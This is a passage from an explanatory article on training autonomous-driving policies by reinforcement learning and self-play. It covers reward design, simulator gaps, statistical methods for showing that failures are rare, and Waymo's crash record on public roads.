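where $\bar A_{\max}$ is a running average of the largest advantage in recent batches. This removes about 80% of steps and more than doubles the speed of training. In tests with about 30% of the computing budget, it also gave a better final policy. Without the filter, performance on one benchmark levelled off substantially lower, and cars failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time.

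The filter resembles Feng and colleagues' removal of uncritical states and has a similar weakness. At the hill crest with $q = 0.5$ and a baseline of −3, ordinary approaches have advantages of 2 or 3, while a collision has an advantage of about −50,000. A collision in the batch would push the threshold above 100, so the learner would discard every ordinary approach and lose the evidence about how much slowing reduces the return. The effect is milder in Gigaflow because its collision penalties are far smaller.

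Gigaflow also adds hazards on purpose. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The training data excludes these drivers' own mistakes, but the other drivers have to learn to drive around them. This uses the old idea of showing a hazard more often, but without importance weights. Gigaflow's results are therefore good evidence for scale combined with data selection and added hazards, but weaker evidence for scale alone.

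Self-play may be less essential than proponents of scale suggest. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car in mixed traffic with self-play, in which up to ten other vehicles trained on the same policy. Self-play had no consistent advantage, even though its runs had twice as many updates.

### Fifty thousand scenes

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) worked on a smaller scale in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. They took starting positions and goals from nine-second scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, and ran 2 billion steps of self-play in a day on one graphics processor. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Excluding cars that started almost at their goals, the collision rate was 0.5% and the off-road rate was 0.6%. About 9% of scenes still had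 at least one failure, and the cars crashed roughly once every 30 minutes of driving.

Many of the worst failures happened in unusual places. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates, and cars also struggled with tight corners and crowded junctions. Fewer than 2% of the cars in the training data had to reverse or make a U-turn. When Cornelisse and colleagues altered 13 scenes to put the goals behind the cars, the share that reached them fell from 100% to 54%. Another 15 minutes of training on those scenes brought it back to 100%. This is a strong argument for targeted practice over more of the original training, but the cars were tested on the same 13 scenes they had practised on, so the result can't show that they had learned U-turns in general.

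Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) later measured directly how much variety helps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, they trained policies on 10 to 50,000 Waymo scenes and tested each policy among replayed human drivers in 200 scenes with many crossing paths. A replayed driver follows the recorded route whatever happens and may hit the test car from behind, so the researchers counted at-fault collisions separately.

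| Training scenes | At-fault collisions, no human data | At-fault collisions, 30 minutes of human data | All collisions, no human data | All collisions, 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 50.1% | 37.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 34.3% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 12.2% | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 8.7% | 6.0% |

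Going from 10 scenes to 10,000 cut at-fault collisions by a factor of more than ten. With 50,000 scenes they were slightly higher than with 10,000, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Total collisions continued to fall, but slowly.

The likely reason is that most scenes involve little interaction, so the learner only occasionally practises the difficult cases. Adding more scenes from the same source doesn't change the proportion of difficult ones. For future work, Cornelisse and colleagues suggest the kinds of special methods that scale was supposed to replace: practising more on scenes with large advantages, hiding other vehicles from some drivers, and training against people who don't react.

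### What half an hour of human driving changes

Self-play has another weakness, which *SPACeR* (2025) identifies as one of the main obstacles to using it on real roads. A policy can learn habits that work well among copies of itself but that no human would expect. For example, it could learn to drive through narrow gaps, which causes no crashes in self-play if the other cars always make room.

To correct this, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small network to copy 30 minutes of expert human driving. They then trained the main policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a penalty for actions to which the first network gave low probability. The rest of the reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

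In 10,000 ordinary test scenes with replayed humans, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. With three hours of human data the rate was 0.6%, and 30 hours did no better. The collisions were also less severe. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23% to 2%. The cars hurried less, taking 64 steps on average to finish a scene instead of 38. But they left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

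On its own, the copying network trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of scenes without a failure, so the policy can't have learned to drive well from that network. The human data seem to have helped the policy settle on one of the many ways of driving that self-play makes possible.

Practising among their own copies left policies less prepared for human traffic, and the reverse was also true. Policies that practised only among replayed humans had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% with those humans, but 0.8–1.2% among their own copies.

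### More practice at the wrong thing

More simulated driving can't correct a badly chosen reward. In the 2025 study by Cornelisse and colleagues, a car earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision, after which it could keep driving. A car that collided once and still reached its goal therefore scored 0.25, while one that waited until time ran out scored 0. The researchers found that cars with distant goals tried to squeeze through gaps and collided more often.

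Gigaflow's reward has a version of the same problem. Its heaviest penalty for a collision at 20 metres per second is 5, and reaching a goal earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, arriving a second later reduces the reward by about 0.0033. Suppose that slowing at the hill crest delays the driver by one second. If there is a stopped vehicle beyond one crest in 10,000, keeping speed lowers the expected reward by only 0.0005, or 0.0006 if the crash also forfeits the goal. So even Gigaflow's most cautious driver should keep its speed, and a trillion more training steps would only make that more certain.

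*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes such problems in an attempt to build on Gigaflow. The researchers trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. On the main routes of CARLA, a standard driving simulator, the policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. On Waymax, they collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

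This was not a strict replication, because the networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, the map was different, and the policies were trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500. More scale might close part of the gap. But the 57-year policy, which used a more modern network design, collided about half as often on Waymax as the 630-year one, so the amount of driving wasn't the only thing that mattered.

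Some of the failures look like successful learning of the wrong lesson:

- The reward penalised crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the cars' own lane. In 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car drove round the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the rest came from a difference between CARLA's definition of a violation and theirs.
- The map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the reward included nothing for stopping. Cars usually ignored stop signs when nobody was coming. In 14% of the violations inspected, they failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.
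- In 63 tests where a car on a side road met one on a main road, there were no collisions, but the car with priority gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the yield lines changed the result in only one test.

The last result is the most worrying for real traffic. The cars avoided each other by negotiating, which works if both are willing to give way. A human driver on the main road who expects the other car to wait may not give way. More self-play would give both cars more practice at the same negotiation. Gigaflow's policy seems to have had a similar reward but ran very few red lights, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why.

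### Dangers the simulator doesn't contain

More simulated driving helps with a rare danger only if the simulator includes that danger. If there is never a stopped vehicle behind a simulated hill crest, even a billion approaches will only teach the car more reliably never to slow down there.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists several dangers that Gigaflow lacks, including construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow's pedestrians follow the same equations of motion as its cars, so a simulated person steers like a very small vehicle and can't step sideways into the road.

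A policy may handle a danger that was missing from its training by treating it like something familiar. Gigaflow represents obstacles as parked vehicles, and a car that has learned to avoid those may well avoid a construction barrier. The Gigaflow policy also handled real street layouts and sensor errors that were not in its training. But nobody can know in advance which new dangers will be similar enough to familiar ones for the policy to handle them.

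TerraZero, a simulator from the company Applied Intuition, adds the missing dangers directly. It takes street maps from real datasets and fills them with randomly generated traffic, roadworks, crashed cars and people crossing. It runs at 1.3 million steps per second on a single graphics processor, and its training favours the most informative data. A single policy trained without human demonstrations took first place on both a standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a test of unusual situations such as roadworks and jaywalkers. TerraZero changes the maps, the vehicle physics and the sampling as well as the dangers, so we can't tell from these scores how much each change contributed. It can include only dangers that its designers have thought of, or that someone has recovered from driving logs, as World Engine does.

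Most of these simulators also give the policy a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A real car has to work this out from its sensors, so these simulators leave out the danger that its cameras will miss a pedestrian. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from simulated camera images instead. The simulator draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes and runs about 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. Even at that speed, the researchers found that training a large camera-based network directly with reinforcement learning took too much computation. They first trained a small policy that receives the list of objects, then trained the large network to imitate it while driving among copies of itself. Finally, they adapted the part of the network that interprets images to real camera data.

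More self-play steadily improved the results. On HUGSIM, a test with realistic images, the best version averaged 38.5 points, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. Its lead came from scenes of medium difficulty, where it scored 52 and the network trained on human driving scored 35. In HUGSIM's extreme scenes, it scored lower than that network, 22 to 33.

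## How can anyone tell that failures have become rare enough?

A car that never slows at the hill crest has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test approaches without a collision, and one that slows 99% of the time has a 99.9% chance. A collision-free test of that length therefore barely helps to tell the two cars apart, although the first collides 100 times as often as the second.

### The rule of three

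If a policy fails with probability $p$ and the test episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure probability still compatible with such a test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

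Under the rule of three, showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. Gigaflow could run that many approaches to the crest in a quarter of a second, so the number of episodes required is mainly an obstacle for slower simulators and real machines.

Good policies often fail this test. A policy that fails once in 20,000 episodes, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer to it:

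| Failures allowed | Episodes needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a policy failing once in 20,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 32% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

The engineer has to choose a row before testing starts, because extending the test whenever a failure occurs gives a bad policy several chances to pass. Conditions must also occur as often in the test as they will in use, and the policy must stay the same throughout. Strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero after any retraining.

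### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Training usually produces many saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and engineers deploy the one that tests best. Suppose that 50 checkpoints all fail slightly more than three times in 1,000 episodes, and each is tested for 1,000 episodes. Each has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one shows none is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. An engineer who picks a checkpoint with no failures and applies the rule of three will wrongly conclude that it fails at most three times in 1,000 episodes.

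Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh episodes solves this. The alternative is to require stronger evidence for each of the 50 checkpoints, which raises the 3 in the rule to about 6.9. Each checkpoint would then need 69,000 episodes without a failure, instead of 30,000, to show a failure rate below one in 10,000.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, compared 50 checkpoints of a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay standing. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never fallen, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Choosing the last checkpoint would not have been a good solution either, because reliability rose and fell during training. With more targeted testing, the researchers quickly found the weak checkpoints and selected a policy that was more than three times as reliable.

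### Learning from weaker versions where to look

The humanoids chosen for the main tests typically fell once in 110,000 episodes, after about 300,000 episodes of training. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run 330,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the training took.

A network that predicted which starting poses lead to a fall would save most of those tests, but the finished policy supplies too few falls to train one. Uesato and colleagues used falls from earlier in training instead:

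1. Record each training episode's starting conditions, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the policy was using, and whether it failed.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the other three.
3. Draw 10,000 starting poses from the usual distribution and run the finished policy only from the one with the highest prediction.
4. Repeat with new poses until the policy fails.

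Another experiment used a simulated racing car on randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as failure. Step 3 used 1,000 tracks for the car.

| Episodes needed to find a failure (median of five agents) | Random testing | Failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The search for a fall took 6 minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours. With the time to train the predictor included, it took 61 times less computing time. A simpler method, which retried the conditions that had caused failures in training, needed about 10,000 episodes to find a fall for a typical humanoid. For one humanoid it found none, because that policy had learned to handle the retried poses but could still fall from others.

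One fall proves that the policy can fail, but it doesn't reveal how often. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the natural probability of starting condition $x$ and $f(x)$ the predicted chance of failure from it, they drew conditions in proportion to

$$P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

and weighted the results to correct for this. The square root appears because the same starting condition can lead to a failure in one run and not in the next. The variance of the estimate depends on the average of the squared weight times the chance of failure, and sampling in proportion to the square root makes that as small as possible. If the starting condition fully determined the outcome, $f$ would always be 0 or 1 and the root would make no difference.

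Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% probability, took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For the car, it took 750 instead of 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for the search, because the search can stop at the first weakness it finds, while an estimate of the rate has to include every way of failing.

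### When earlier failures mislead

The predictor has to rank conditions correctly by how dangerous they are, and that ranking may change during training. Its estimates don't have to be accurate in absolute terms, because overestimating the danger of every condition tenfold would leave the ranking and the sampling unchanged.

Suppose early versions of a car ran into stopped vehicles, while the final version avoids those but sometimes pulls out in front of motorcycles. If a predictor trained on the early crashes were used to choose the test scenarios, most of them would involve stopped vehicles. Motorcycles would hardly ever appear, so a crash with one would carry an enormous weight in the risk estimate. Most tests of a practical length would include no such crash and underestimate the risk.

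Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest some protection. Their predictor for the humanoid gives higher estimates to poses unlike any in its data. They also propose running random tests alongside the targeted ones, and using the random result if it contains at least several failures. Running both at most doubles the number of tests, but it offers no protection when failures are so rare that random testing finds none, which is when the engineer most needs the predictor. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates for the humanoid only because they had also simulated 20 million random episodes.

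### Changing the conditions during an episode

Choosing the starting conditions is of little use if the danger arises later, for example when another driver swerves. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, therefore adjust the conditions at every step. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation, learns an estimate $v(s)$ of the probability that an episode will end in a crash from state $s$. It then changes the probability of each disturbance $e$, such as a manoeuvre by another vehicle, from its natural value $P(e \mid s)$ to

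$$\hat P(e \mid s) \propto P(e \mid s)\,\frac{r + v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows and $r$ is 1 if the disturbance causes a crash at once and 0 otherwise. A disturbance that doubles the chance of a crash becomes twice as likely in the test. If $v$ were exactly right, every test episode would end in a crash, and the weight of each would equal the true crash probability, so a single episode would be enough.

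In practice $v$ is only an estimate. Xu and colleagues tested a simulated car that turned left across the path of another vehicle and crashed 1.7 times in a million attempts. Their method's estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes, whereas random testing needs 1.76 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. But the estimates from five runs averaged 2.8 per million with a standard deviation of 2.9, so a single run could easily be off by more than the true rate.

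The cross-entropy method, which CeSoR uses to find hard conditions, made a more dangerous error. It produced many crashes but estimated their natural probability at almost zero, probably because it had concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. Its average error, by the usual measure, was still lower than the new method's, at 1.7 per million compared with 3.1. That measure is a poor guide for choosing a safety test because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

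Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, show how a test can miss half the danger. They trained networks to push over a balanced pendulum that fell only about twice in 100,000 episodes under natural disturbances. One version learned by a method resembling a policy gradient. To provide enough failures to learn from, its training first counted milder deviations as failures, then gradually raised the threshold.

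With 50,000 episodes, random testing gave errors of about 100%, because only about one fall was expected in that many episodes. When the size of the push could vary continuously, a single network usually learned to topple the pendulum to one side only. Its estimates were about half the true value and barely differed between runs, so an engineer who repeated the test would have gained false confidence. Two networks, each able to specialise in one side, reduced the error to about 10%. Random testing would need roughly 5 million episodes to reach that precision, according to Corso and colleagues' formula.

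The researchers knew both ways a pendulum can fall, but nobody can list all the ways a car might crash. Corso and colleagues also report that their methods failed in early trials that required controlling many disturbances at once. Like Xu and colleagues, they need a simulator in which the engineer knows the natural probability of each disturbance and can change it.

### Testing cars in more dangerous traffic

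Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, trains a network only on critical states, and can train it either to give a fair test or simply to cause crashes. In the fair test, the surrounding vehicles drive as recorded humans do, except that at critical moments one of them may make a hostile manoeuvre, with a probability that the network sets. Each crash reduces the network's reward in proportion to the crash's importance weights. The network therefore learns to make realistic crashes frequent, so that no single crash dominates the estimate. Moments that the network leaves alone don't affect the weights, so the weights don't explode on long drives and make importance sampling useless.

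On a simulated highway, crashes became about 20,000 times as common. The number of tests needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights. The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Adjusted traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
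| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000-fold |

In the track tests, a real car reacted to simulated vehicles. Feng and colleagues checked the first highway test by simulating 234 million drives in natural traffic, and found the same crash rate and a similar mix of crashes. Nobody could check the track results that way, because it would take tens of millions of real drives.

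As in training, the weights are correct only if the simulator has the true probabilities. The traffic model mainly covers other vehicles and the shape of the road, and leaves out hazards such as bad weather. The training method also mattered, because when the network gathered its own training data under its current policy, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared their traffic model with police records in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. They then made the traffic more dangerous and tested Autoware, a free driving program, for about 3,500 laps. Autoware's estimated crash rate was about 3,000 per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

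Matching the human crash rate is a useful check on the simulator, but it covers only humans driving among other humans. Drivers may react differently to a car that stops for no visible reason, as Autoware sometimes did. In one roundabout, Autoware got stuck whenever another vehicle edged in at a particular position, a fault its developers fixed after the test.

Liu and colleagues combine this statistical test with a fixed set of 14 driving situations, of which Autoware passed six. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 26 of 33 cases, some of them easy. They cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test of only rare dangers would miss many of the situations that lead to crashes. A Tesla passed all ten cases they tried on a track, but ten passes can't rule out a failure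 rate of 25%, even if the cases had been random samples of such situations.

### The record on public roads

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to provide direct evidence. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that motor insurers fund, compared the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with human drivers in the same areas and years. The records for human drivers include only crashes reported to the police, while those for automated cars also include other crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of the automated cars' crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% qualified. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

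Carrier Management (2026) gives the underlying count as 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.6, but the human rate was about 4, so luck can't explain the difference. The researchers' judgement about which crashes count as reportable is a larger source of doubt, though it may well have made Waymo look worse by comparison, because people don't report every crash they should. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

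Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million miles up to the end of June 2026. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three instead of 58. With only three events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. It is even harder to show a reduction in rarer crashes. If humans have some kind of crash once in 100 million miles, 270 million miles without one would fall just short of the 300 million needed under the rule of three to show a lower rate.

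Both comparisons measure the safety of a whole engineered system, including its sensors, its maps and the company's choice of where to drive. They can't show how much of that safety comes from reinforcement learning, let alone whether a policy-gradient method could achieve it by itself.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that there had been a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem recurred. Waymo then suspended freeway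 rides in its other markets.

The crash statistics could not have given much warning of this. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash, and an earlier edition of Waymo's analysis took its human benchmarks from surface streets, not freeways. Smart Cities Dive lists other situations the cars have mishandled, including flooded streets, stopped school buses and emergency vehicles. These situations make up so little of the total mileage that the average crash rate can keep falling even if the cars keep making the same mistakes.

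Cars in one fleet are also likely to share a weakness, so three cars at the same closure are not three independent tests. To find out whether a correction has worked, an engineer has to count different closures instead of miles. Showing that the cars now enter fewer than one closure in 100 would take about 300 different closures without a car entering any of them.
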